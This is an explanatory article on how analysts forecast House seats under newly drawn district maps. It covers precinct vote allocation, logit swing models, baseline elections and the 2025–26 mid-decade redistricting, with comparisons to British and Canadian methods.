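# Forecasting seats under proposed district maps from past precinct results

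## What it means to forecast seats for a map no one has voted under

A seat forecast for a new district map is an estimate of how many seats each party would win in an election under that map, before anyone has voted under it. Analysts make these forecasts when a state redraws its districts, often before the new lines are adopted. They start with votes from earlier elections and assign them to the new districts. They then use a statistical model to account for what past votes cannot show, mainly how much opinion will shift before the next election and how much each district will differ from the overall shift.

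These forecasts are needed because of how Americans elect legislators. Each member of the US House of Representatives represents a single district, and the candidate with the most votes there wins the seat, by any margin. Six states have only one House district. The other 44 must divide their territory into districts, which they normally redraw once a decade, after the census. This is called redistricting, or gerrymandering when the people in charge draw the lines to benefit their own party.

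Gerrymandering works mostly through packing and cracking, terms that the U.S. Supreme Court explained in Rucho v. Common Cause (2019). Packing concentrates a party's supporters in a few districts, which the party wins by far more votes than it needs. Cracking divides them among several districts so that they fall short of a majority in each. In an imaginary state with five districts of 100 voters, parties A and B have 250 supporters each. If B's mapmakers pack 90 of A's supporters into one district and leave 40 in each of the others, A wins one seat. If A's mapmakers instead put 54 of the same supporters in each of three districts and 44 in each of the other two, A wins three. The maps also differ in how easily a shift in votes would change the result. If A lost five points in every district, it would lose all three of its seats on the second map, while on the first it would have to gain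 more than ten points to take any of B's four.

Looking up how a district last voted doesn't work once its lines move, because the district keeps its number but gets different voters. ABC News' *9 states have new US House districts for the midterm elections* (2026) reported that Republicans in Tennessee set out to reshape the 9th District in Memphis, and that the resulting population shifts were even bigger in the 5th, which used to lie in the middle of the state. About 69% of Utah's potential voters have a new district number. Even if a district kept most of its voters, its last House result would be misleading because it partly reflects who ran there, such as a well-known incumbent or a candidate with no opponent.

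Analysts therefore use results from precincts, the smallest areas for which American officials count and report votes. According to *A dataset of US precinct votes allocated to Census geographies with precision*, the 48 contiguous states and the capital had about 177,600 precincts in 2020, with an average of about 900 votes each. That is roughly 400 precincts per House district, small enough that analysts can combine them to rebuild almost any proposed district.

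### From precinct votes to a seat count

The forecast is a chain of steps, and at each one the analyst makes a choice that another analyst might make differently.

1. Add up past precinct votes inside each proposed district.
2. Choose the past election, or the average of several, that will serve as the baseline, meaning the vote share the district would have had in those contests.
3. Translate the baseline into an expected vote for the legislature, since the past votes usually come from presidential races.
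4. Add a shared swing, the shift that all districts undergo together in one election.
5. Add a district error, the part of each district's result that neither the baseline nor the shared swing explains.
6. Count the seats, then repeat the last three steps thousands of times with new random values for the swing and the errors.

The two-party vote share excludes votes for minor candidates. If a district casts 55,000 votes for the Democrat, 45,000 for the Republican and 5,000 for others, the Democratic two-party share is 55%, although the Democrat received 52.4% of all votes. Swing is the change in the two-party share between two elections, so a fall in the Democratic share from 55% to 52% is a swing of three points toward the Republicans.

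The logit rescales a party's share of the vote by taking the natural logarithm of that share divided by the other party's. A share of 55% has a logit of ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20, an even split has a logit of 0, and 45% has a logit of −0.20. In close districts, a change of 0.04 in the logit is about one percentage point. Toward the extremes, the same change is fewer points. Adding 0.20 moves a district from 50% to 55%, but a district at 90% only to about 91.7%. Modellers like this property because no swing can push a district past 100%.

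A compact example of the whole chain comes from Kenny, McCartan and colleagues (2023), in *Widespread Partisan Gerrymandering Mostly Cancels Nationally, but Reduces Electoral Competition*. Their baseline is the average of the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes in each precinct, which they add up for the districts that states enacted after the 2020 census and for thousands of alternative districts that a computer drew. They chose presidential elections because the same candidates are on the ballot everywhere. Their model for one district in one election is then a simple sum:

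logit of the district's vote share = baseline + shared swing + district error

The structure goes back to Gelman and King's *A Unified Method of Evaluating Electoral Systems and Redistricting Plans* (1994). Kenny and colleagues moved it to the logit scale and used the presidential baseline directly as the expected House vote. PlanScore's *Unified District Model* (2025), the method behind a website that scores district plans, instead uses elections since 2011 to estimate how legislative votes have followed presidential votes. It can also add an advantage for incumbents.

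Suppose a state has three districts with Democratic baselines of 58%, 51% and 44%. The table shows two simulated elections, one with a shared swing of −0.10, about two and a half points toward the Republicans, and one with a shared swing of +0.15 toward the Democrats. The last number in each sum is the district error. The numbers are invented, but their size is realistic. In House elections since 1976, Kenny and colleagues estimated a typical shared swing of about three points and a typical district error of four or five.

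| Democratic baseline | As a logit | First simulated election | Second simulated election |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 0.32 | 0.32 − 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.27 (57%) | 0.32 + 0.15 − 0.02 = 0.45 (61%) |
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.04 − 0.10 + 0.12 = 0.06 (51.5%) | 0.04 + 0.15 − 0.25 = −0.06 (48.5%) |
| 44% | −0.24 | −0.24 − 0.10 − 0.08 = −0.42 (40%) | −0.24 + 0.15 + 0.14 = 0.05 (51%) |

Democrats win two seats in both runs, but not the same two. After several thousand runs, the fraction in which they win a given district is their probability of winning it. The fractions in which they win zero, one, two or three seats are the forecast for the state. The average number of seats they win across all runs is the expected number, which need not be a whole number.

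The model separates swing from district error because they affect the seat total differently. District errors partly cancel, since a party that does unexpectedly badly in one district may do unexpectedly well in another. A shared swing pushes every close district the same way, which produces the very good and very bad years at the ends of the range.

### Three questions about the same map

Asking how many seats a map would give a party can mean any of three things. The answers can differ a good deal, as they do for Georgia's 12th District, in the east and southeast of the state. Kenny and colleagues use this district to illustrate their model, with a Republican baseline of 56.1% under the lines drawn after the 2020 census.

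Adding up precinct votes shows who would have won a past election under a proposed map. On the average of the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes, Republicans carry the 12th District, and the only doubt is about the quality of the precinct data. Many published seat counts are simply the number of districts that one presidential candidate would have carried. This method counts a district at 50.01% as a whole seat, the same as one at 80%, while the forecasting model counts the 50.01% district as about half a seat for each party.

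*The essential role of statistical inference in evaluating electoral systems*, a reply to the mathematician Daryl DeFord and colleagues, grants that such counts of past votes give interesting descriptive statistics. But it denies that they can settle whether an electoral system is fair, because fairness depends on elections that have not happened. The objection seems right for forecasting, though no model is needed just to count how many districts a candidate carried in 2024.

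A forecast of who will win the next election depends on that year's conditions, including the national mood and the candidates. Suppose the mood has moved five points toward the Democrats since the baseline elections. The Republican's baseline share of 56.1% is a logit of about 0.245. Subtracting 0.20 for the shift leaves 0.045, or just over 51%. Allowing for district error, the model of Kenny and colleagues gives the Republican a 59% chance of winning.

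To forecast a map's results over a decade, the analyst averages over many possible national moods, because nobody knows what the mood will be in each of the five House elections between one census and the next. The Republican chance in the 12th District is then 83%, or about four elections in five. It is higher than 59% because the average includes good Republican years as well as bad ones. The figure also assumes that each election's swing is drawn anew while the baseline stays fixed, so the forecast will become less accurate for a district whose population is steadily changing.

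Some tools give an answer that mixes the last two questions. PlanScore centers its prediction on an election resembling 2024 in most respects, but its error bounds are wide enough to cover the partisan swings of the previous decade. Another kind of question is about elections under different rules. *JudgeIt II* (Gelman, King and Thomas, 2010) describes a program that can estimate, for example, what an election would have looked like if term limits had kept incumbents from running.

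### Who uses the forecasts, and why they matter now

Seat forecasts have long had a broad audience. Gelman and King (1992) reported in *JudgeIt I* that the users of their first program included judges, partisans, governments and private citizens in many states. This is the developers' own account, but later evidence supports it.

Mapmakers who want a partisan advantage need to know how thinly they can spread their voters without losing seats in a bad year. Independent commissions also need forecasts. Colorado's mapmakers, for instance, must maximize the number of competitive districts, which requires estimating how each district will vote. Courts hear the forecasts as expert evidence. Kosuke Imai, one of the scholars behind the Georgia example, has been a paid expert witness in redistricting cases in Alabama, Kentucky, Ohio and South Carolina. In Rucho, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that federal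 courts cannot decide claims of partisan gerrymandering, so disputes about partisan advantage as such now belong to state courts and state constitutions.

Journalists and scholars mostly ask about the country as a whole. For the maps in force in 2022, The Economist and the journalist Nathaniel Rakich each estimated that Democrats would win 210 of the 435 House seats if the national vote were tied, while the political scientist Christopher Warshaw and colleagues estimated 205. Scholars also try to separate the effects of mapmakers' choices from those of geography. *Gerrymandering and geographic polarization have reduced electoral competition* (2025) does this by comparing enacted maps with ensembles, large sets of maps that a computer draws without regard to party.

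Most of this work used to follow the census. In July 2025, President Trump urged Republicans to redraw House districts mid-decade, before the November 2026 elections. Texas acted first, and California responded. In April 2026, a US Supreme Court decision weakened the Voting Rights Act's protection of districts with large minority populations, and several Southern states then redrew their districts too. Nine states went into the November elections with new maps, and ABC News carried an estimate that about one potential voter in ten nationwide was in a different district from 2024. The table draws on two state-by-state guides by an Associated Press reporter, *A state-by-state guide to the redistricting fight* (Lieb, 2026) and *Republicans won the redistricting battle* (Lieb, 2026).

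| State | Origin of the new map | Intended gain |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Republican legislature, August 2025 | 5 Republican |
| North Carolina | Republican legislature, October 2025 | 1 Republican |
| Ohio | Mostly Republican panel, October 2025; the state constitution required a new map | 2 Republican |
| California | Democratic legislature, with voters' approval in November 2025 | 5 Democratic |
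| Utah | State judge, November 2025 | 1 Democratic |
| Florida | Republican legislature and governor, May 2026 | 4 Republican |
| Tennessee | Republican legislature and governor, May 2026 | 1 Republican |
| Louisiana | Republican legislature and governor, May 2026 | 1 Republican |
| Alabama | Republican legislature; the US Supreme Court allowed its use in June 2026 | 1 Republican |

The intended gains are 15 seats for Republicans and six for Democrats, a net Republican gain of nine. Counts from the summer of 2026 are one seat higher for Republicans because they include Missouri, whose governor had signed a new map in September 2025. Missouri held its August primary under that map, but in late September 2026 the US Supreme Court ended the dispute, and the state had to return to its 2024 districts. Earlier, the state senates of Indiana, South Carolina and Maryland had not passed new maps, and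 Virginia's Supreme Court had struck down one that could have given Democrats up to four seats.

As Lieb noted in May, tallies like these "presume past voting patterns hold in November." They show who would have won under the new lines if people had voted as they did before, but readers can easily mistake them for predictions of the next election. The difference was particularly important in 2026 because the president's party had lost House seats in every midterm of the previous two decades. A shared swing against the Republicans was therefore likely, and a count of past votes doesn't account for one.

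## Turning precinct results into votes for new districts

To add up past votes inside a proposed district, an analyst needs each candidate's vote count in every precinct and the precinct boundaries in effect on election day. Nearly all states publish precinct results, but only about two-thirds publish statewide precinct boundaries, according to *Precinct-Level Data Sources* by the Redistricting Data Hub, an organization that collects data for people who draw or evaluate maps.

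Collecting precinct results still takes months. *It's here* (2025), from the elections site The Downballot, describes how the site calculated the 2024 presidential vote in all 435 House districts. Very few states publish results by district, so its staff gathered precinct returns from hundreds of counties, some of which don't post them online. Most states take a month or more to certify their results, and the unofficial numbers can change a lot before then.

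### Finding the boundaries

Local election offices draw the precincts, usually county by county, and each keeps its map in whatever format it chooses. In 2018, students called all 88 counties in Ohio to ask for precinct maps. According to Districtr, a website for drawing districts, 46 counties sent shapefiles, the standard format for digital maps, 27 had PDFs, eight sent paper maps, including highway maps with marker and tape on them, and seven had nothing. *United States precinct boundaries and statewide partisan election results* (Amos, Gerontakis and McDonald, 2024), which describes collecting maps for the whole country, reports that in rare cases officials described boundaries aloud. Old boundaries are the hardest to get, because offices often erase them soon after drawing new ones.

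Where no precinct map exists, analysts can build one from a voter file, a list of registered voters with their addresses and precincts. They plot the addresses and draw a shape around those that share a precinct. The New York Times did this for all of Kentucky and Nebraska when it mapped the 2024 election. The shapes are least accurate where few people live, so the errors there affect fewer votes. Analysts can also reuse an older map. The Redistricting Data Hub's 2024 precinct map of Nebraska uses the Census Bureau's 2020 voting districts unchanged in 36 counties.

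The analyst then has to match each row of votes to a shape on the map. Precincts in different counties often have the same name, and the vote table may list precincts that aren't on the map. The Times could not match about 0.1% of its 2024 precinct results.

### Dividing a precinct between two districts

When a precinct falls entirely inside a proposed district, the analyst simply adds its votes to the district's total. When a new line cuts through a precinct, the analyst must estimate how many of its votes came from each side. Mapmakers usually build districts from census blocks, the smallest areas for which the Census Bureau publishes population counts. A census block is often a single city block, and the average precinct is about sixty times larger, according to *When Boundaries Collide* (Amos, McDonald and Watkins, 2017).

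The usual solution is to spread each precinct's votes over its blocks in proportion to some count of people, then add up the blocks in each district. The Redistricting Data Hub's *Virginia 2024 General Election Results Disaggregated to the 2020 Block* (2026) describes a typical procedure:

1. Take each block's voting-age population from the 2020 census and subtract the people in prisons.
2. Assign every block to a single precinct.
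3. Divide the block's adjusted population by the total for its precinct. This fraction is the block's weight.
4. Multiply each candidate's votes in the precinct by the weight.
5. Round to whole votes so that each candidate's total stays the same.

If a precinct reported votes but has no adults in the census data, its blocks get equal shares of its votes. If an inhabited block lies outside every precinct on the map, the Hub looks up its residents in a voter file. For Wisconsin, it used the nearest precinct in the same county instead.

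The choice of weight matters most when a new district line separates different kinds of residents. Suppose voters in a precinct cast 480 Democratic and 320 Republican votes, and a new line puts the precinct's west side in one district and its east side in another. The west side has more children and more unregistered adults.

| Weight | West | East | West's share | Votes assigned to the west | Democratic margin in the west |
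|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total population | 1,200 | 800 | 60% | 288 D, 192 R | 96 |
| Voting-age population | 770 | 630 | 55% | 264 D, 176 R | 88 |
| Registered voters | 450 | 550 | 45% | 216 D, 144 R | 72 |

The choice of weight moves up to 120 votes from one district to the other but changes the Democratic margin in the west by only 24 votes. All three methods make the west side 60% Democratic because the whole precinct was 60% Democratic.

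A prison would make the population weights much worse. If the west side also held 600 prisoners, its share would rise to 69% by either total or voting-age population, although few of the prisoners could vote, so the Hub subtracts prisoners. *A dataset of US precinct votes allocated to Census geographies with precision* instead uses household population, which also leaves out people in nursing homes.

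Registered voters should usually be the best of the three weights, since they are closest to the people who voted. The addresses in a voter file also help with blocks that straddle two precincts. *Statistical Assessments of Representational Reforms* (2026), a study of Los Angeles, gives the example of a block with six voters in one precinct and four in another, and assigns 60% of the block's population to the first precinct and 40% to the second. The standard method would assign the whole block to the precinct that covers more of its area.

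But even a perfect count of voters cannot show whether the two sides voted alike. Suppose the registered-voter weight gives the correct number of votes from each side, but the west side was 75% Democratic. The west side then cast 270 Democratic votes and 90 Republican ones, a margin of 180 instead of 72, and the east side voted Republican, 230 to 210. This 108-vote error is more than four times the largest difference between the weights.

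Because ballots are secret, nobody can test the assumption that when a district line divides a precinct, voters on both sides of the line support the parties in the same proportions. *A dataset of US precinct votes* defends the assumption as plausible because precincts are small and their residents tend to be similar. That seems reasonable for most precincts, but the assumption is less safe when a mapmaker seeking a partisan advantage has a reason to cut a precinct where its neighborhoods differ.

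### How large the errors are

The published tests measure errors in the number of people or votes, not in how the votes divide between the parties. Amos and colleagues used 16 states and the District of Columbia, where census blocks fit neatly inside precincts, so they knew each precinct's true voting-age population. They then estimated it from block groups, which average about 51 blocks. When they divided each block group's population among precincts by area, they missed the true number by an average of 264 adults per precinct. Using a land-use map, which helps distinguish housing from forests and shops, reduced the average error to 147.

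*A dataset of US precinct votes* checks a similar land-use method against the addresses of North Carolinians who voted in November 2020. The average error was 186 votes per census tract, and the average tract cast about 2,006 votes. Splitting precinct votes by area instead gave an average error of 209. Some of the error comes from the comparison data, since 3.8% of the voters' addresses could not be placed on the map.

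Errors in a House district should be much smaller in percentage terms. Most of its 400 or so precincts usually lie entirely inside it, and analysts can divide the others with block counts, which are more detailed than the data in these tests. In a district with 360,000 votes, the 108-vote error from the example would change the margin by 0.03 percentage points, far less than the typical district error of four or five points in House elections. A state legislative district has fewer voters, so the same error would change its margin more.

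Small errors can still change the count of districts a candidate carried. Kamala Harris won Ohio's 13th District by 183 votes in 2024, so two errors of 108 votes in Donald Trump's favor would have shown him winning it. The Downballot avoided this by getting exact figures from state officials for the two counties that the 13th shares with other districts.

Assigning each block to one precinct adds some error too, but in most states it is tiny. In 2008, about 95% of blocks belonged to a single precinct, and many of the others had no residents. But 28% of inhabited blocks in Wisconsin and 20% in California were split between precincts or matched none. Wisconsin's share seems to have been high because its precinct map was old and followed the blocks of the 2000 census, while Amos and colleagues used those of 2010.

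### Ballots reported only by county

A more serious problem arises when a county reports all its mail or early votes as one total. The returns may list them under an "Early Voting" precinct with no territory. The New York Times left such counties out of its 2024 map. It also left out all of Alabama, Alaska and Louisiana because they did not report absentee votes by precinct. Some counties in North Carolina had the same problem. Alabama, Louisiana and North Carolina had new House maps in 2026, so forecasters could not leave them out.

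According to Amos and colleagues, the usual method is to divide each candidate's votes that are reported only countywide among precincts in proportion to the candidate's other votes there. The Redistricting Data Hub's *Precinct Boundaries and Election Results* mentions dividing them by voting-age population as another option. The two methods can give very different results. Suppose a county has two precincts of equal population. On election day, Democrats won precinct A by 300 votes to 100 and lost precinct B by 100 to 300. The county also reports 600 Democratic and 200 Republican mail votes without a precinct breakdown.

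| Precinct | Mail votes divided by each candidate's election-day votes | Mail votes divided by voting-age population |
|---|---|---|
| A | 750 D, 150 R (83% Democratic) | 600 D, 200 R (75% Democratic) |
| B | 250 D, 450 R (36% Democratic) | 400 D, 400 R (50% Democratic) |

Both methods reproduce the county's total of 1,000 Democratic and 600 Republican votes, so the choice doesn't matter if the whole county lies in one district. If a new line separates the two precincts, precinct B could come out solidly Republican or evenly split, depending on the method. The first method is probably better, because people who vote by mail tend to have politics similar to their neighbors'. It can still be inaccurate if mail voting was much more common in some precincts than in others.

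Analysts can sometimes use a coarser map to avoid guessing which precincts absentee votes came from. Detroit counts absentee votes in groups that often include several precincts. The Times got a list of the precincts in each group from the city clerk and combined the precincts' other votes into the same groups. The resulting map is accurate but less detailed, and an analyst would still have to divide the votes of any group that a district line crosses.

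### Moved boundaries and missing files

Precincts also change between elections. Officials merge them to save money when they expect low turnout, split them when they outgrow their polling places, and redraw them to fit new legislative districts. An analyst therefore has to put the results of two elections on the same precinct map before averaging them.

*Quantifying Gerrymandering in Ohio* (2026) moves the results of eight statewide races from November 2026 onto the precincts of 2020. A 2026 precinct that matches one older precinct keeps its votes intact. If a 2026 precinct covers parts of several older ones, the study estimates the share of each older precinct's voting-age population that lived inside the new boundary and scales the older precinct's 2020 presidential votes by that share. If the overlap is unknown, or a county has not published precinct results, the study divides the 2026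 votes in proportion to the 2020 votes. This keeps the totals correct, but the estimates largely repeat the 2020 pattern, so they will not show whether one part of a county has moved toward the Republicans since 2020 and another toward the Democrats.

Sometimes the precinct results are missing altogether. PlanScore had no usable 2020 presidential data for new plans in Kentucky and South Dakota, so it used the 2016 vote there. Kenny and colleagues instead estimated Kentucky's 2020 precinct results from 2016 precinct results and from county results, which they had for both years. Their formula shifts each precinct by the change in its county:

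logit(precinct in 2020) = logit(precinct in 2016) + logit(county in 2020) − logit(county in 2016)

Suppose a county moved from 30% Democratic in 2016 to 33% in 2020, which raised its logit by 0.14, from −0.85 to −0.71. The same change would raise the logit of a precinct that was 40% Democratic in 2016 from −0.41 to −0.27, or about 43.4% Democratic. A precinct at 5% would rise only to about 5.7%. Kenny and colleagues adjusted turnout in a similar way, using logarithms.

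The estimate is good when a county's precincts resemble one another and shifted by similar amounts, but it can be poor in a polarized county, even if all the precincts shifted equally. For example, if a county has two precincts of equal size, one 10% Democratic and the other 90%, and the county moves from 50% to 55%, the formula puts the precincts at 12% and 91.7%. Their average is about 52%, three points below the county's actual result. A larger shift, chosen to make the precincts add up to the county total, would fix this.

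No method based on county totals can recover shifts that differed between neighborhoods in the same county. This would have been a bigger problem in 2024, when The Downballot found that the sharpest moves toward Trump were in heavily Latino districts. The Democratic margin fell by 23 points in New York's 14th District, which covers parts of the Bronx and Queens, while Harris improved on Joe Biden's 2020 margin in 19 other districts. Kentucky is easier because it has 120 mostly small counties and only six House districts. Most counties can stay whole, and the analyst can use the actual vote for those.

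### Who publishes the data

Most public work on new maps relies on data from the Voting and Election Science Team (VEST), a small group based mainly at the University of Florida that joins precinct results to boundaries for the whole country. University of Florida Election Lab's *Precinct Data* lists redistricting commissions in New Jersey, Ohio and Virginia among VEST's users, and judges have weighed evidence based on the data in at least nine states. PlanScore uses VEST data, as does Dave's Redistricting, a website where anyone can draw districts and see how they would have voted.

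VEST's files for 2016, 2018 and 2020 are free for noncommercial use. Only paying subscribers can get the 2022 and 2024 files, because the group no longer has a donor to cover the cost. It hopes to make them public as the 2030 redistricting approaches, but subscriptions do not yet pay for the work. The Redistricting Data Hub, which distributes files from VEST and others, offers free precinct results with boundaries for all 50 states from 2016 through 2020. Its coverage of later elections varies by state.

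The 2024 precinct results became available while states were already redrawing their maps. VEST first published its 2024 results for Texas on July 22, 2025, and the Texas legislature passed its new map in August. In September, PlanScore still lacked 2024 presidential results by precinct and was using those from 2020. The Hub retrieved a public presidential file for Kansas that month. By April 2026, the Hub had 2024 votes divided among census blocks for Virginia, Wisconsin, Maryland, New York, West Virginia and Hawaii. New York's precinct boundaries and results came from one analyst, Ben Rosenblatt.

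The Downballot publishes results by district for the whole country and shares the precinct returns behind them. But results for existing districts are of little use for a new map, and the precinct returns come without boundaries, so they must be matched to precinct maps before they can be totaled by new district. These gaps help explain why people assessing the same new map in 2025 could start from different elections, even before considering which one would make the best baseline.

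### When there are no precinct results

In British general elections, officials publish results only for whole constituencies, the equivalent of districts. When constituency boundaries change, analysts must therefore estimate how each transferred area voted. They use local election results, which are available by ward. Before the 2024 general election, the BBC, ITV News, Sky News and the news agency PA Media commissioned such estimates to show what the 2019 results would have been in the new constituencies. They called these estimates notional results.

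Rallings and Thrasher (2024), in *Guide to the New Parliamentary Constituencies*, explain the method through Rochdale, near Manchester, which lost one ward to a neighboring constituency. In the 2019 local elections, the Conservatives received 4,134 votes in all of Rochdale's wards, including 429 in the ward that was moving. In that year's general election they received 14,807 votes in the constituency. The estimate of their general election vote in the ward is therefore:

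429 ÷ 4,134 × 14,807 = 1,537

The same calculation gives Labour 3,096 votes in the ward. Subtracting each party's ward votes from its actual total leaves 13,270 Conservative and 21,379 Labour votes in the new Rochdale. The ward's votes go to the neighboring constituency.

The method requires each party's support to be distributed among the wards in the same way in local and general elections, but the party's total vote can differ. In Rochdale, each local Conservative vote stands for about 3.6 votes in the general election, while each local Liberal Democrat vote stands for only 0.7. The distribution is harder to establish where a party had no local candidate. If one party won a ward unopposed, Rallings and Thrasher first look for earlier years in which the ward had a full contest. If there were none, or if only one major party was missing, they give each missing party the same share of the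 electorate that it received in its worst ward in the constituency.

Only the transferred areas need estimates, so a constituency that barely changes keeps most of its real votes. But in the average English constituency, the voters who joined or left amounted to 30% of the old electorate. Nationally, the notional results gave the Conservatives 372 seats instead of the 365 they had won, and raised their majority from 80 to 94.

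General election votes are not counted by ward, so these estimates can't be checked against actual ward totals. Rallings and Thrasher also warn that people might have voted differently if they had lived in another constituency. Rochdale was safe for Labour, but the neighboring seat was close enough that voters moved into it might have had more reason to turn out or change parties. American analysts largely avoid this problem when they use presidential votes, because voters across a state choose among the same presidential candidates and, outside Maine and Nebraska, their district doesn't affect the outcome.

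Canada publishes results by polling station, so its main difficulty, as in the United States, is dividing the votes from stations whose areas are split by new boundaries. Elections Canada's *Transposition of Votes to the 2023 Representation Orders* applies the 2021 election results to 343 new districts. The law requires this official transposition because parties' past votes affect who may recommend election workers.

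Elections Canada knows which registered voters cast a ballot, where they live and whether they voted on election day, in advance or by special ballot, which includes voting by mail, but not whom they chose. In one of its invented examples, a polling station has three votes for Party A and two for Party B. Two of its five voters live in the new district, so that district gets two-fifths of each party's votes, or 1.2 for A and 0.8 for B. The agency calculates advance votes separately, using those voters' addresses.

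This is better than using population or registration, since the weights count actual voters. It still requires assuming that a station's voters on both sides of the line split the same way. That assumption is most doubtful for the roughly one million special ballots, about 6% of those cast, because officials report them only for whole districts. Elections Canada knows how many of these voters lived in each area but assigns every area the same party split. The usual American method for countywide mail votes varies the party split with each precinct's other votes but doesn't account for where the mail voters lived. An analyst with a good voter file could combine the two methods.

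In the Canadian calculation, the Conservatives rose from 119 seats to 126 and the Liberals fell from 160 to 157, in a House of Commons with five more seats. Elections Canada checked that each party's votes in each province added up to the original totals, apart from rounding. This check can catch lost or duplicated votes, but not votes assigned to the wrong district within a province.

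## Which past elections to use as the baseline

The partisan lean of the new 28th District of Texas, a mostly Hispanic district on the Mexican border, depends on which past election an analyst uses. According to The Downballot's *Texas Republicans pass new gerrymander targeting five House Democrats*, Trump would have carried it by 55% to 44% in 2024, but Biden would have carried it by 54% to 45% in 2020. The Texas Tribune (2025) calculated that Ted Cruz, the Republican senator on the same 2024 ballot as Trump, would have won it by only 0.1 points under the lines first proposed. Even with perfect precinct data, an analyst could rate the district as comfortably Republican, tied or Democratic.

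For the baseline, analysts usually use the latest presidential election, an average of the last two, or an average of all recent statewide races, which adds contests for governor, US senator and lesser offices.

### Presidential races or all statewide races

Presidential candidates are the same everywhere, so one district cannot look more Democratic than another just because a stronger Democrat ran there. Candidates for governor and senator are the same only within a state, so those races are suitable for judging one state's map but not for adding up districts across the country.

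The latest presidential election also provides the most recent data. In *Did Mid-Decade Redistricting Make Congressional Districts Less Competitive?*, the political scientist Jonathan Rodden describes a dispute over this within the Republican Party in 2025 and 2026. Supporters of new maps said that recent results showed where voters had changed sides since the census, so the party could gain safe seats without additional risk. Skeptics feared that the new lines would spread Republican voters too thinly to hold seats in a bad year. The supporters won in Texas, Florida, Missouri, North Carolina and Tennessee, and lost in Indiana, Nebraska, Kansas and South Carolina.

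A single election can be a poor baseline because it may have been unusual. Rodden notes that inflation hurt the party in power in 2024, and that Democrats suddenly lost ground in South Texas and in the centers of large cities. Because such shifts may not last, specialists usually examine all statewide races over several election cycles.

Individual statewide races can be even more unusual than presidential ones. Decision Desk HQ's *Don't be a dummy about 2026 gerrymandering* (2025) cites North Carolina's 2024 race for governor, which the Democrat won easily against a scandal-ridden Republican. In Ohio, Senator Sherrod Brown carried several districts in 2018 that no other Democrat had won in years. Averaging many races reduces the effect of such results.

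A simple average of past races can also give some years more weight than an analyst intends. Texas elects its governor, attorney general and most other state officials in midterm years, so averaging all its statewide races gives heavy weight to 2018 and 2022. An analyst can avoid this by averaging the races within each year first, then averaging the years.

### Averaging two presidential elections

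Kenny and colleagues calculate their average of the 2016 and 2020 presidential votes precinct by precinct, with this formula:

baseline Democratic votes = ½ × (Democratic share in 2016 + Democratic share in 2020) × √(votes in 2016 × votes in 2020)

The shares and votes are for the two major parties only. The square root is the geometric mean of turnout, and the same formula with Republican shares gives the baseline Republican votes. Suppose a precinct cast 1,600 votes in 2016, half of them Democratic, and 2,500 votes in 2020, 60% of them Democratic. The average share is 55% and the geometric mean of turnout is 2,000, so the baseline is 1,100 Democratic votes and 900 Republican ones. Pooling the votes from both years would make the precinct 56.1% Democratic, because 2020 would count for more.

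Kenny and colleagues use the geometric mean, which reduces the influence of very large values, because turnout is skewed, with a few precincts much larger than the rest. For a precinct that grew from 400 votes to 1,600, the geometric mean is 800 and the ordinary mean is 1,000. Both are far below the latest turnout, so either method gives a fast-growing suburb too little weight in its district.

Kenny and colleagues checked whether these district baselines resemble House voting by applying the method to the districts of the 2010s. They compared each baseline with the district's typical House result over the decade, after allowing for national swings. The two generally agreed very well, except in a few districts with unusually strong candidates or regional voting habits. This is good evidence that a two-election average can describe a decade of House elections, but it doesn't show whether the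 newest election alone would have predicted the next one better.

### Whose turnout counts

A district's baseline depends on how many people vote in each precinct as well as on how they vote. A baseline built from presidential results weights each precinct by its turnout in a presidential year, but every second House election is a midterm, when turnout falls more in some precincts than in others.

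Suppose half of a district is 60% Democratic and the other half is 40% Democratic. In a presidential year, each half casts 100,000 votes and the district is tied. If the Democratic half casts only 60,000 votes in the midterm and the Republican half casts 80,000, with the same party split in each half, Democrats get 68,000 of the 140,000 votes, or 48.6%, and lose by almost three points.

The partisan lean of two new Texas districts depends on differences in turnout between groups. The new 9th District, near Houston, is majority Latino and only a quarter white, but it leans solidly Republican, which The Downballot attributed to typically low Latino turnout. It also noted that the new 34th District, on the Gulf Coast, includes part of Nueces County where Republican-friendly voters turn out at higher rates. If Latino turnout rose relative to white turnout, both districts could become more Democratic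 than any past presidential vote suggests.

One remedy is to keep each precinct's presidential vote share but weight it by the number of votes cast there in a past midterm. This accounts for differences in turnout between precincts but not within a precinct, where one party's supporters may be more likely to stay home.

A special election for the Texas Senate shows how large the second problem can be. Jones and King (2026) point out in *Texas redistricting plan unlikely to add 5 new Republican seats* that a Democrat won a district in Tarrant County by 14 points in early 2026, after Trump had carried it by 17. But turnout was 15%, compared with 64% in 2024. Of every 100 voters, about 37 had supported Trump and 27 Harris, while in the special election about nine voted Democratic and six Republican. All nine Democratic votes could have come from the 27 Harris voters. Some people probably did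 change parties, but these totals cannot show how many.

An average of all statewide races partly accounts for this because it includes midterm electorates, but the 2018 results also reflect a national mood that strongly favored Democrats.

### Centering the baseline on a tied national vote

Past election results partly reflect how well each party did nationally that year, and so will the baseline unless the analyst adjusts for it. *Redistricting Reforms Reduce Gerrymandering by Constraining Partisan Actors* (McCartan, Ebowe and colleagues, 2025) needed this adjustment because it compared maps from two decades. For maps drawn after the 2010 census, the baseline was the 2008 presidential election, in which Barack Obama won 53.7% of the two-party vote. For maps drawn after the 2020 census, it was the average of the 2016 and 2020 presidential elections. Without an adjustment, the older maps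 would have seemed better for Democrats partly because the party did better nationally in 2008.

One way to set the baseline is to add the same constant to the logit of each place's Democratic vote share, chosen so that the national vote is exactly tied. A place's baseline is then above 50% if it leans more Democratic than the country and below 50% if it leans more Republican.

The table does roughly the same for the five Democratic seats that Texas Republicans targeted. It takes The Downballot's results for the new districts and subtracts the logit of the national vote, which was 49.2% Democratic in 2024 and 52.3% in 2020.

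| New Texas district | 2024 result | 2020 result | Democratic share if the nation were tied, from 2024 | Democratic share if the nation were tied, from 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9th | Trump 59–40 | Trump 54–45 | 41% | 43% |
| 28th | Trump 55–44 | Biden 54–45 | 45% | 52% |
| 32nd | Trump 58–40 | Trump 54–44 | 42% | 43% |
| 34th | Trump 55–44 | Biden 51–48 | 45% | 49% |
| 35th | Trump 55–44 | Trump 50–48 | 45% | 47% |

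The 28th, 34th and 35th districts look identical on the 2024 vote but quite different on the 2020 vote. In the 28th, the Democratic two-party share fell by ten points between the two elections, with about three points due to the national swing and the other seven to local change. In the 9th and 32nd, most of the difference between the two elections disappears after centering.

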